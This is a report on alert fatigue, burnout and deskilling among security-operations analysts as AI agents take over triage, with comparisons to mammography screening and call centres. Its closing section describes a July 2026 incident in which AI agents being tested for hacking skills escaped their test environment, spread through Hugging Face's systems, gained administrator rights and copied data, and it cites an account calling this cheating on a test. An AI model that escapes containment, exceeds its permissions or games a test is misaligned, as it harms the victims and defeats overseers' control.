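People who watch for something rare get worse at it the longer they watch, an effect researchers call the vigilance decrement. *Readability Research* (2021) notes that people often confuse it with fatigue, although the two are separate. The decrement arises when the items are simple, arrive quickly and seldom include the target. An analyst closing three-minute alerts all night works under roughly these conditions. Spending 40 minutes reconstructing an intrusion may well tire an analyst, but it doesn't meet these conditions.

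*Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) reports that performance on many tasks falls substantially within a laboratory session, which typically lasts 30 to 60 minutes. It adds that many of these tasks are boring and undemanding, so nobody knows how far the results apply to busy, stressful office work. The results justify looking for a decline within the first hour of a monotonous shift, but a SOC can't use them to predict how large it will be.

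People also miss attacks because they are rare. *Hacking The Human* tested this with a simulated inbox of 300 emails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy followed a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. On such a curve, each tenfold drop in the attack rate lowers accuracy by about the same amount, so going from 1% to 0.01% would lower it twice as much as going from 10% to 1%. However, the experiment did not test rates below 1%, and three rates are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

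One explanation is that people who rarely see attacks come to demand stronger evidence before they report one. This is partly reasonable, because an ambiguous email is less likely to be an attack when attacks are rare. But the paper describes the effect as larger than rarity alone would justify.

It also describes a "prevalence paradox", in which the more attacks a filter removes, the more likely people are to miss those that remain. This holds for an email filter that blocks attacks before anyone sees them, but triage software mostly removes harmless alerts, which makes attacks more common in the analysts' queue. In the earlier example of AIDA at 4,000 alerts a day, real attacks made up 0.1% of all alerts but about 8% of those escalated. The rare-target effect should therefore be weaker in that queue and strongest for anyone who reviews the alerts that the software has closed.

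### Burnout

Burnout is a response to prolonged stress at work. Psychologists usually describe it as a mix of exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a feeling of getting nothing done. Tedious alerts can contribute, but so can night shifts, poor management and a lack of prospects.

The most detailed account is *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* by Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues (2015), who did six months of fieldwork in a corporate SOC and then checked their explanation against field notes from a university's SOC. They concluded that burnout comes from vicious cycles of human, technical and managerial factors. A Microsoft summary lists four factors in the model: skills, empowerment, creativity and growth. For example, an analyst whose manager doesn't trust her skills may get only scripted work. She then has little chance to try anything new, so she learns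 little, and the manager still has no reason to trust her.

In this account, burnout is mainly a staffing and management problem. A SOC could halve its false alarms and still lose analysts if they learned nothing from the remaining work. But two SOCs are a small basis for a general model, and fieldwork can't measure how much each factor contributes.

Surveys find high rates of burnout, but their samples are weak. In *Human Performance in Security Operations*, Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn (2025) used the Copenhagen Burnout Inventory, a validated questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. They advertised the survey at a California conference for security chiefs, and 18 of the 19 respondents they analysed were chiefs rather than analysts. Seven met the threshold for personal burnout and six for work-related burnout. Respondents averaged 75 on the question about emotional exhaustion, compared with 38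 among Danish nurses, social workers and other human-service staff in an earlier study.

Every question was optional, and only 5 to 11 people answered each one on burnout. The published rate of about a third includes in its denominator people who skipped too many questions to receive a score. The six personal-burnout questions drew 46 answers, and a score requires at least three answers, so at most 15 people can have received one. Among them, the rate was at least 47%. That rate may overstate burnout, because people who were rarely tired may have been the most likely to skip questions. All nine people who answered the question about tiredness chose "often" or "always".

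Thimmaraju and colleagues also describe larger or more targeted studies. In one from 2023, Australian security staff reported more burnout than healthcare workers after the pandemic. A 2024 study of 35 incident responders identified workload as a major cause of burnout. *A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession* (2025) reports that nearly 46% of security leaders were considering leaving their roles. These findings are all self-reported. Thimmaraju and colleagues know of no public dataset that links the well-being of SOC staff to how well they detect attacks, so the common claim that burnt-out analysts miss more intrusions is probably true but unproven.

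### The Cloud Security Alliance study

One widely publicised experiment did measure whether people's work became less thorough. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes cloud security, ran it with Dropzone AI, which sells the agent being tested. The CSA names Dropzone as joint author in its press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), but Dropzone advertises the data on its *Beyond the Hype* page as independent, with "no vendor spin".

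The study's researchers randomly assigned 148 people in security roles to use either Dropzone's agent or ordinary tools from Amazon and Microsoft, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). Each person investigated two escalated alerts. The first was about unauthorised access to files stored in Amazon's cloud. The second was about failed logins to Microsoft Entra, an identity service, which suggested that someone was trying stolen passwords in bulk.

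The researchers listed seven points that a thorough answer should cover and gave no partial credit. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports how the written answers changed from the first case to the second:

| Change from first case to second | Ordinary tools | With Dropzone's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Points covered | −29% | −16% |
| Length of the investigation steps | −27% | +7% |
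| Length of the conclusion | −20% | −14% |

The CSA calls this evidence that the agent made analysts more resistant to fatigue. But the two cases were different and everyone apparently did them in the same order, so the decline could just as well come from the second case being harder. Accuracy in the group with the agent also fell, from 97% on the first case to 85% on the second. If half the participants had started with the Entra case, the researchers could have separated the two explanations.

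Participants' notes may also have been longer because they reused text from the agent's report, which would keep their answers long even when they were tired. And two investigations take up only a small fraction of a shift, so the result can't show what happens late in a night shift or after months in the job.

Published accounts disagree on how accurate the unaided group was. The CSA's article gives 68% on the first case and 63% on the second, while Virtualization Review gives 86% and 81%. The CSA's summary, "22–29% more accurate", fits the article's figures if it means percentage points. With about 74 people in each group, chance could easily explain a gap between 81% and the aided group's 85% on the second case, but could hardly explain a gap between 63% and 85%. The agent did shorten investigations, which took 45% and 61% less time by the CSA's figures.

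Participants in both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review takes this as a sign that the agent did not create false assurance. The people without the agent were just as confident but wrong more often, so a SOC can't find its tired analysts by asking them how confident they are.

### Measuring the problem at work

Ndichu and colleagues define the loss of accuracy during a shift as

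Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*),

where *Q*(0) is the share of alerts an analyst judges correctly at the start of the shift and *Q*(*t*) is the share after *t* hours. They count a SOC as having alert fatigue when this loss, the false-positive rate or the share of uninvestigated alerts exceeds a limit that the SOC sets for itself. The second and third of these can be high for other reasons, such as a bad rule or too few staff. The accuracy loss is closest to what a manager wants to know, but it requires knowing the right answers, so most SOCs will start with something easier.

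**Workload questionnaires.** Ndichu and colleagues recommend NASA-TLX for trials of generative AI in the SOC. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the simplest version averages the six ratings. Suppose an analyst gives physical demand 10, performance 40 and the other four scales 80, 70, 75 and 85. The average is 60, but it would be 70 without physical demand, which hardly applies to a desk job. Reporting the scales separately is better. The questionnaire takes a few minutes and can show that a new tool has made the work more frustrating. It doesn't show whether anyone missed an attack, and analysts may adjust their answers if their manager reads them.

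A SOC can compare time per case in the first two hours of a shift with the last two, using only alerts of the same kind, since night and day bring different work. It is hard to predict whether times will rise or fall. *Cognitive Depletion in the Wild* (2017), a case study of one laboratory analyst, counted both slower decisions and rushing as signs of depletion. If some cases get slower and others faster, the average may not change, so the spread is worth recording too. Recorded times also include interruptions.

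**Depth of notes.** The CSA recommends tracking which expected steps analysts record and how much they write. This is easy to track, but it doesn't measure whether their decisions are correct. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from their own workplace. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but hardly ever gave a correct justification. Short notes may therefore come from analysts who decide correctly but can't explain why. When an agent drafts the report, as the Companion did at the university SOC, the report's length mostly depends on the agent rather than the analyst.

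**Repeated cases.** To estimate Δ*Q*, a SOC can put past cases with known answers back into the queue, with names and dates changed, and compare results early and late in the shift. Showing the same case to two analysts, or to one analyst some weeks apart, also reveals how consistent their judgement is, though consistent answers can still be wrong. The main drawback is that a SOC needs about 265 early cases and 265 late ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 83% correct to 73%. Ten analysts who each received one case per shift would take about eleven weeks. The work would take 353 hours at 40 minutes a case, or about 27 hours at three minutes, so the method suits quick triage better than long investigations.

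Old cases can also be too familiar. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method that injects synthetic attacks into a SOC's monitoring and scores the analysts' reports. It also describes an experiment designed to compare a configuration that produced fewer irrelevant alerts with a noisier one. Injected attacks test analysts on something they haven't seen, but they also make attacks more frequent, so analysts may be more alert during the test than on an ordinary night.

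**Suppression of rules.** Analysts who can't keep up with a noisy rule often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in certain cases. A growing number of exclusions can be a sign of strain that analysts haven't reported. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) counted exclusions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. About 31% of the changes that narrowed a rule only added an entry to an existing list, so a SOC that counts rules or conditions will miss these changes. The count doesn't distinguish a careful exception for one backup program from a blanket one that silences a whole server. SigmaHQ is also a shared library, so a SOC under daily pressure may have a very different ratio.

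### Remedies

Tuning the rules addresses the problem most directly because it removes the false alarms themselves. In the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts at one SOC regularly reviewed old tickets with their customers to find alerts that nobody wanted. Many SOCs put this off. A 2026 survey by SANS and Anvilogic, cited in Vectra AI's *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*, found that 59% of teams tracked their false-positive rate but only 14% made reducing it a priority. Two-thirds of the false positives came from vendor-supplied rules.

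There is little evidence that tuning makes people better at spotting attacks. In Layman and Roden's experiment, participants worked faster when there were fewer false alarms, but they did not clearly recognise more attacks. A SOC can therefore expect tuning to save time, but it would need to test its own analysts before assuming that they will also spot more attacks.

Tuning also has a downside, because exclusions build up unnoticed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force three years after someone added them. One was added in December 2022 because Microsoft Defender upgrades were setting off a rule about deleted system tasks. The reason was sound, but the rule includes no date or condition for reconsidering the exclusion. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when the rule was the only one in the collection for a particular attack technique.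 Many old exclusions may still be justified, since the harmless program may still be running. A SOC can check by giving each exclusion an owner and an expiry date, and starting its reviews with the rules that have no backup.

Laboratory evidence supports breaks. If attention fades within an hour of monotonous checking, a pause or a change of task within that hour is a reasonable precaution. There seems to be no published trial of break schedules among SOC analysts, so the best length and timing are unknown. Breaks also require staff, because an analyst who takes ten minutes off in every hour has 17% less time for cases. If she was busy 80% of the time before, she will now be busy for 96% of her time at her desk, and by the queueing formula the mean wait for a 40-minute case rises from 160 minutes to 16 hours. The real increase would be smaller if she took her breaks when the queue was empty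 or worked faster after them.

Rotating analysts between triage, threat hunting and writing detection rules fits the burnout model of Sundaramurthy and colleagues because it gives them varied work and a chance to learn. According to Microsoft's summary, creativity also suffers when tasks don't vary. Neither source includes a test of rotation, and a SOC with two people on shift would halve its triage capacity by moving one of them to hunting. Rotating people weekly may be easier than rotating them hourly and could help against burnout, but it wouldn't improve attention late in a shift.

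Only reasoning, not data, supports limiting how many cases an analyst has open. An analyst with three unfinished cases has less to keep in mind than one with fifteen, and may make fewer mistakes when she returns to one. The limit doesn't reduce the total work, but it leaves the other twelve cases in the shared queue, where a free colleague can take one and a manager can see how many are waiting. If the SOC also scores analysts on the number of tickets they close, the limit may encourage them to close cases early to make room.

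## Judge the effect of leaving people only the hard cases

Breaks and rotation are remedies for monotonous work, but the work changes once software closes the easy alerts. An analyst may then spend her whole shift on cases the software couldn't settle. People in the field have opposite expectations about how this affects her.

### Relief or loss

The optimistic view is that analysts who no longer handle routine alerts have more attention for real intrusions. Scott Beale, chief executive of the certification body ISC2, describes a shift towards "higher-value work" in the press release for ISC2 (2026). Some practitioners agree. One of the 58 surveyed by Boughton and Reid in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* reported going from 500 alerts a day to 50, most of which now mattered.

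On the pessimistic view, the easy alerts were useful. A three-minute alert gave the analyst a rest between difficult ones, kept her in practice at searching, and showed her what ordinary activity looks like. Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (2026) describes junior analysts who work the same phishing lure dozens of times until they know what is normal and can notice what isn't. The university analysts who tested the Companion relied on this kind of knowledge to close 15 tunnel alerts. If an agent starts closing such alerts, the next analyst the university hires may never see an ordinary one, and she will have less knowledge to draw on when a tunnel opens on a server in the finance office.

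The claim that easy alerts let analysts recover is the weakest part of the pessimistic view. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens, and long stretches of monotonous checking also wear down attention.

Escalation rules usually ignore both possibilities. In a position paper, Conklin and colleagues argue that the common rules use the model's confidence and uncertainty to decide who handles a case, but not the load on the person who receives it. In their naval example, operators are most loaded in the same conditions in which an intrusion does the most damage. They argue these points without measuring them.

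To decide between the two views, a SOC would have to test analysts on equally hard cases before and after the change. It can't just compare their overall accuracy, because the agent leaves them harder cases than they used to get. If the optimists are right, analysts will judge more of the test cases correctly, or the same number in less time, and will still do so a year or two later. If the pessimists are right, analysts will mistake more unusual but harmless events for attacks, and they will do badly when someone switches the agent off. New hires should do worst, because they never practiced on the easier cases.

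Both views could be right at different times. An analyst with five years of triage experience may feel relief immediately, while the lack of practice may show only when her knowledge goes out of date or someone without that experience replaces her. A survey in the first year would therefore detect only the relief.

There appears to be no published study that follows analysts who handle only escalated cases. The Cloud Security Alliance experiment gave each person two escalated alerts, which is far too short a test. Boughton and Reid call for studies that follow SOCs over time, but there may not be many suitable SOCs to study yet. In the Vectra AI survey that Techzine reported, AI handled only 17% of the workload on average.

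### What security staff report

In May 2026, ISC2 surveyed 856 cybersecurity professionals who used AI at work. According to its report, *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), 65% spent more time than a year earlier deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% spent more time reviewing or validating AI output. On stress, 48% said AI had reduced it, 32% said AI had increased it and 21% reported no change. The table compares people whose stress rose with those whose stress fell.

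| Answer | Stress rose | Stress fell |
|---|---|---|
| More time deciding when to trust AI | 76% | 57% |
| More time reviewing or validating AI output | 74% | 57% |
| Often expected to act on AI output without fully understanding its origin | 34% | 23% |
| Highly concerned about over-reliance on AI | 71% | 56% |

Extra checking is associated with extra stress, but most of the people whose stress fell were also doing more checking. Perhaps checking replaced tedious work for some people and was added to the existing work of others. The survey can't confirm this, and stress may instead lead people to check more or to notice the checking more.

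The ISC2 survey also covers the whole profession, including many jobs besides triage. Of its respondents, 35% said they spent less time on hands-on tasks, 32% said they spent more and 33% reported no change. An average over such different jobs is weak evidence about an analyst whose queue holds only hard cases.

Being blamed for an AI's mistakes may add to the strain of such a queue. Half of the respondents said that their organisation holds human decision-makers accountable when an AI recommendation leads to a wrong outcome. ISC2 also reports that 89% have experienced such outcomes, but that figure includes everyone who answered the accountability question without saying that it had never happened. Some of them may have been describing company policy rather than something they had experienced.

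Swimlane, which sells security automation, surveyed 500 security staff and leaders at American and British organisations that already use AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* reports that 88% found their work more satisfying with AI and 35% had more time to investigate complex threats, but 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills. Help Net Security notes that this last group was about as satisfied as those who said AI had helped them learn (91% and 92%). A manager who asks only about job satisfaction would therefore not find out that some staff think AI is limiting their skills.

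Confidence is an equally poor guide. In the Swimlane survey, 92% of respondents believed they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts missed 46% of the attacks that were shown to them with a wrong "not malicious" verdict.

Among Boughton and Reid's respondents, 84% said AI had filtered or reduced irrelevant alerts, and 62% reported a significant change in their routine, including less triage and more investigation. The researchers recruited mostly through LinkedIn. Only 68% of respondents worked for organisations that used AI, so the 84% may be a share of that group only. The study covers older kinds of machine learning, not language-model agents.

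More people in the surveys report relief than strain, which supports the optimists about how people feel. But none of the surveys measured how well analysts judge hard cases.

### Breast screening, the closest comparison

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although more than 99% of the women screened do not have cancer. Software can now score each exam for risk and take over part of the reading. These programmes follow women for years, so they can count the cancers that screening missed, which few SOCs can do for attacks.

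Radiologists read easy mammograms faster than hard ones, just as analysts handle easy alerts faster. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, radiologists spent about 39 seconds on exams that the software had labelled normal and 67 seconds on the rest. They could see the label, so part of the difference may come from trust in the software. If the software labelled half of all exams normal and nobody read those, total reading time would fall by 37%, but the remaining exams would take about a quarter longer on average than the full set did. Software also saves less time on difficult exams. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a comparison of radiologists in Singapore, AI help saved 18 seconds on an exam without cancer and 11 seconds on one with cancer.

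Researchers have tried several ways of dividing the reading. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, one radiologist read each exam with a low or intermediate risk score, and two read each exam with the highest scores. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives its early results. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial that left low-risk exams unread. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* describes how a third group calculated what would have happened if radiologists had read only the exams for which the software's assessment was uncertain.

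| | Sweden, first 80,033 women | Spain, 31,301 women | Calculation for unsure cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people read | Every exam at least once | Exams not rated low-risk | Exams the software was unsure about |
| Cut in reading work | 44% | 64% | 38% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI triage and with ordinary double reading | 6.1 and 5.1 | 7.3 and 6.3 | 6.6 and 6.7 |
| Women called back for more tests, with AI triage and with ordinary double reading | 2.2% and 2.0% | 5.5% and 4.8% | 2.4% and 2.4% |

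The Spanish trial is the closest example of a hard-case queue. Radiologists read only about 36% of the exams, and about 15% of those led to a callback, compared with 4.8% when they read everything. They found one more cancer per 1,000 women and called back about six more women per 1,000 who did not have cancer. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a harder queue improved radiologists' attention, because the software also helped them read the remaining exams, and that help alone could explain the extra cancers. The reported cut in work seems to count readings rather than hours, since it nearly equals the share of exams that nobody read.

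The Swedish trial has the best measure of missed cancers, the number that appear between screening rounds. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, among nearly 106,000 women. A person still read every easy exam once, so the trial supports reducing routine work but provides no evidence about eliminating it.

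The calculation for unsure cases assumes that radiologists would judge these exams as they did when easy ones were mixed in, which is the point in dispute. The triage results in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* depend on the same assumption. They come from a modelled workflow that would have cut reading work by 44% and callbacks by 5.8%, while missing one cancer that routine double reading had found.

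Results also vary between programmes. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled three randomised or paired trials and found 13% more cancers with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 17% fewer to 55% more. They found a clearer gain of 22% in non-randomised studies, but warn that differences between the groups of women could produce that pattern. They conclude that every programme should test the software on its own exams before relying on it.

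The time an agent saves on triage can be lost to later work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated what Norway would gain if software replaced one of the two radiologists who read each image. Reading would take 3.3 person-years instead of 6.5, but it makes up only 9% of the radiologists' work, so their total work would fall by about 4.5%. Each callback takes a radiologist about an hour. If the callback rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra tests would take 4.6 person-years, which is more than the time saved on reading. By their figures, a rate just under 5% would cancel the gain. In a SOC, a deep investigation is the equivalent of a callback, and a few more each week could use up the hours saved on triage.

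These results apply only partly to security. A mammogram holds most of the evidence in one place and takes about a minute to read, while the evidence in a hard security case is scattered and may take an analyst 40 minutes to assemble. Attackers also change their behaviour to deceive the software, which tumours don't do. And since Norwegian radiologists spend most of their day on other work, removing every easy exam would still not give them whole days of hard ones. The screening results are therefore good evidence that software can take over part of a routine task without more misses, but very little evidence of how eight hours of difficult judgements, night after night, affect a person.

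### Call centres and content moderators

Call centres seem a natural comparison, because chatbots now answer many simple questions and leave people the complicated ones. The best-known call-centre study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), examined about 5,000 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies while they handled chats. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced gained most. But they still handled easy chats, so the study didn't test the effect of leaving people only the hard cases.

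The study does offer evidence about loss of skill. When the software stopped making suggestions during outages, support agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before getting it, so they had apparently learned from it. Security analysts may learn less this way. A support agent can usually tell within minutes from the customer's response whether an answer worked, but an analyst who dismisses an alert about a real attack may never find out.

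Content moderators also judge what automatic filters can't settle, but their distress is poor evidence about security analysts, who mostly read logs. Moderators see violence and abuse, so their distress can't be attributed to the difficulty of the decisions.

### Does skill fade without routine work?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators, who must also take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, because something has already gone wrong. But operators get less practice as the automation becomes more reliable, so their manual skill declines and they recall knowledge more slowly.

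Early results can hide the decline in analysts' skills. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to security and quotes her concern that automated systems relied on people who had once done the work by hand, "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". A SOC that automated triage last year is in the same position, because its analysts learned the job on the alerts that software now closes.

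The most direct recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

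The cause of the decline is open to dispute because the study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. The centres were also busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 colonoscopies (734 of them with AI), 74% more than in the first, and hurried doctors may find fewer growths. The patients may have differed too. Even if AI caused the whole decline, the study looked at doctors who had grown used to software marking suspicious spots on a screen, and did not test the effect of removing easy cases. Those doctors resemble an analyst who usually sees an agent's verdict and one day has to work without it.

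One optimistic answer to Bainbridge is that hard cases are practice too. An analyst who investigates ten difficult cases a day instead of two should get better at investigating, and skill at closing routine alerts may no longer be worth keeping. How well this argument holds probably depends on the case. Analysts can build the technical skill to take apart a suspicious program by working on hard examples, but judging a strange login depends more on having seen hundreds of harmless ones at the same company.

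Among ISC2's respondents, 37% said AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36% said it had not. Most (62%) did not believe that AI had reduced the need for foundational skills, while 26% thought it had. If analysts still need those skills but get less practice, employers will have to deliberately provide the practice that analysts used to get from triage.

### Fewer first jobs, or different ones

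Junior analysts have the most to lose, because they used to start with routine alerts. In the ISC2 survey, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year, and 12% said it had increased the need. Yet 53% believed AI was creating new kinds of entry-level role. These answers are compatible if the new roles are fewer or demand more experience. In the Swimlane survey, 37% expected higher requirements for entry-level jobs, and another 10% expected juniors to have fewer chances to gain experience.

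Managers describe a gentler change in a survey of 534 security and IT leaders in Britain, Canada and the United States by Strike48, a security start-up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports that 42% were retraining Tier 1 analysts to supervise agents, 38% were moving them into investigation and 30% were adding entry-level analysts. These figures give only limited support to the article's suggestion that fears about junior jobs should ease, because 70% of leaders did not report adding entry-level analysts, and the SOC may not refill the post of a Tier 1 analyst who moves up. Leaders may also see the change more favourably than their staff do. In the Swimlane survey, three-quarters of leaders said their organisation used AI extensively across several security functions, compared with about half of practitioners, though the two groups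 worked at different organisations.

None of these surveys counted jobs, and one year's hiring plans can't show whether there will be enough experienced analysts in ten years.

Some vendors argue that AI will train juniors faster. At the Infosecurity Europe conference, Brett Candon of Dropzone AI described new "tier-1.5" analysts who supervise and audit AI investigations from their first day. Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI said that beginners learn the basics faster by taking apart the work of an AI companion. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI SOCs Will Still Need SOC Analysts, Security Vendors Say* reports both claims but gives no data for either. The call-centre study makes them plausible, because novices there did learn from the software. But a beginner can't easily audit a kind of investigation she has never done, and she may learn a fluent report's mistakes as readily as its methods.

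### Keeping routine cases in the queue

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. The SOC equivalent is giving analysts a few of the alerts that the software would have closed. Nobody appears to have tested this in a SOC, but the extra work for analysts is easy to estimate.

In the earlier example, software that closed all 900 easy alerts left analysts with 100 hard ones, or 4,000 minutes of work a day. Returning 5% of the easy alerts to analysts, or 45 alerts at 3 minutes each, adds only 135 minutes, about 3%. But it restores little of their old experience, because an analyst who used to see about 64 easy alerts per shift would now see about five.

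A SOC could instead give all 45 practice alerts to one junior analyst, which would take a bit over a quarter of her shift, or more while she was slow. She should judge each alert before seeing the agent's verdict, since otherwise she would mostly practise agreeing with it. The 45 should also be a random sample, because a trainer who picks interesting alerts will give her a false idea of what is normal.

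Titus's own team moved its existing staff to harder investigations after its software made five permanent Tier 1 posts unnecessary. The team turned the remaining Tier 1 work into an internship for university students. Titus argued that a SOC still needs people who can do this work in case the AI stops working. Interns can provide that cover only while they work there, so the SOC would also have to hire some of them or have its permanent staff keep practicing Tier 1 work.

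A Danish breast screening programme gave the easy cases to its most experienced radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases*, one senior radiologist read each exam that the software classified as likely normal, and two radiologists read each of the others. Detection improved and false alarms fell, but the study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed. This arrangement makes sense where the main aim is to catch the software's mistakes, but juniors should get the easy cases when the aim is to teach them.

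### Pairing juniors with experienced analysts

Routine alerts teach a junior analyst what normal activity looks like, but almost none of them are attacks. She can learn to investigate by working on hard cases with a senior analyst. She should write down what she thinks happened, and which record would confirm or refute it, before hearing the senior's view. Talking with the senior also teaches her local facts that no agent's report contains, such as which administrator always forgets to log changes.

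Pairing takes more analyst time than returning easy alerts. If two people share 10 of the 100 hard cases each day, the second person adds 400 minutes, or 10% more work. Without extra staff, analysts who were busy 80% of the time would be busy 88% of it, and by the queueing formula for one analyst, the mean wait for a 40-minute case would rise from 160 minutes to almost five hours. A SOC therefore has to staff for training or pair people only when the queue is short, though in a busy SOC the second option may mean the training never happens.

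Formal AI training is a separate need. In Boughton and Reid's survey, 57% of respondents had received none, although their organisations were using AI. A course can explain how an agent searches and where it tends to fail, but it can't replace the experience of tracing a real login through six systems.

### Drills on past incidents

Drills let a SOC choose what analysts practise. An instructor takes an old incident, restores the logs as they stood on the first day and asks analysts to investigate without the agent. If ten analysts each spend two hours a month on drills, that takes 20 of their roughly 1,700 working hours. Good choices include cases that the agent closed wrongly and harmless events that looked alarming, so that analysts can't assume every drill is an attack.

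Bainbridge noted that the main weakness of simulator training is that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She concluded that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. A team that only memorises the right answer to the 3CX case, for example, will be no better prepared for the next compromised supplier. General strategies for an analyst might include checking whether a log source was working before trusting a search that returned nothing, or asking who could confirm an explanation.

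Drills can also reveal whether people are losing skill. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a suitable design. Radiologists read exams without AI in one session and with it in another, six weeks apart to make them less likely to remember the images. A SOC could do the same with a dozen old incidents, starting half of its analysts with the agent and half without. If unaided results fall from one year to the next on equally hard cases while aided results hold steady, analysts are probably coming to depend on the agent. With ten people and a dozen cases, only a large fall would stand out from chance, so the analysts' written answers are also worth keeping because they may show what was missed, such as that nobody thought to check whether the device was new.

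## Prepare for an attack that outruns the shift

A real attack may set off dozens of alerts on a Saturday night, when the people best able to judge them are at home, whereas a drill presents analysts with a single incident at an hour the instructor chose.

### Why hard cases arrive together

An intruder who gets into one system usually tries others, and each attempt can set off another alert. Estimates of average waiting time assume that cases arrive independently, so they are far too optimistic during an intrusion. Suppose an intrusion produces 60 escalated alerts in two hours, and each takes 40 minutes to investigate. That is 40 hours of work. Two analysts who are already busy 80% of the time have a combined 24 spare minutes per hour. If they keep up with their ordinary cases, they will need 100 hours, or more than four days, to clear the extra alerts.

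When a familiar attack, such as a phishing campaign, sets off 60 alerts, analysts can use a playbook to work out the first and apply the answer to the other 59. A new attack has no playbook, and at first nobody knows that its alerts belong together. If the analysts divide the 60 alerts between them, each sees a few fragments of the attack that look minor. They may also all need help from the same colleague, perhaps the only one who can reverse-engineer a suspicious program. Calling in more junior analysts then only lengthens the wait for that person's help.

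### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into internal systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. It published a longer one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

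Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security records, and says that correlating several signals from that triage revealed the compromise. By then the intruder had spread through several internal clusters, or groups of servers, over a weekend. The table shows how many attacker actions investigators recovered for each day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

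| Day (UTC) | Actions recovered | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from OpenAI's test environment |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spread through internal systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Further spread with stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying of data, until the security team cut network access |

Accounts differ on when the attack began. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, and noze give 9 July, while SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* gives the weekend of 11 July. The two dates probably mark different events. According to Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*, the agent took 4,914 actions elsewhere in the first two days, before it touched Hugging Face. In *A technical timeline of the July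 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes a passage of the timeline that puts the agent inside the company's infrastructure for about two and a half days, which also fits a start on 11 July.

For the defenders, then, the attack began on a Saturday. Of the 12,699 actions recovered from that day on, 91% took place before Monday.

### Detection, escalation or response?

Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that AI had helped it to "match the adversary's speed" in the investigation after the attack. According to noze, the agent gained administrator rights across several clusters at 22:43 UTC on Saturday. Its last recorded action was 39 and a half hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday.

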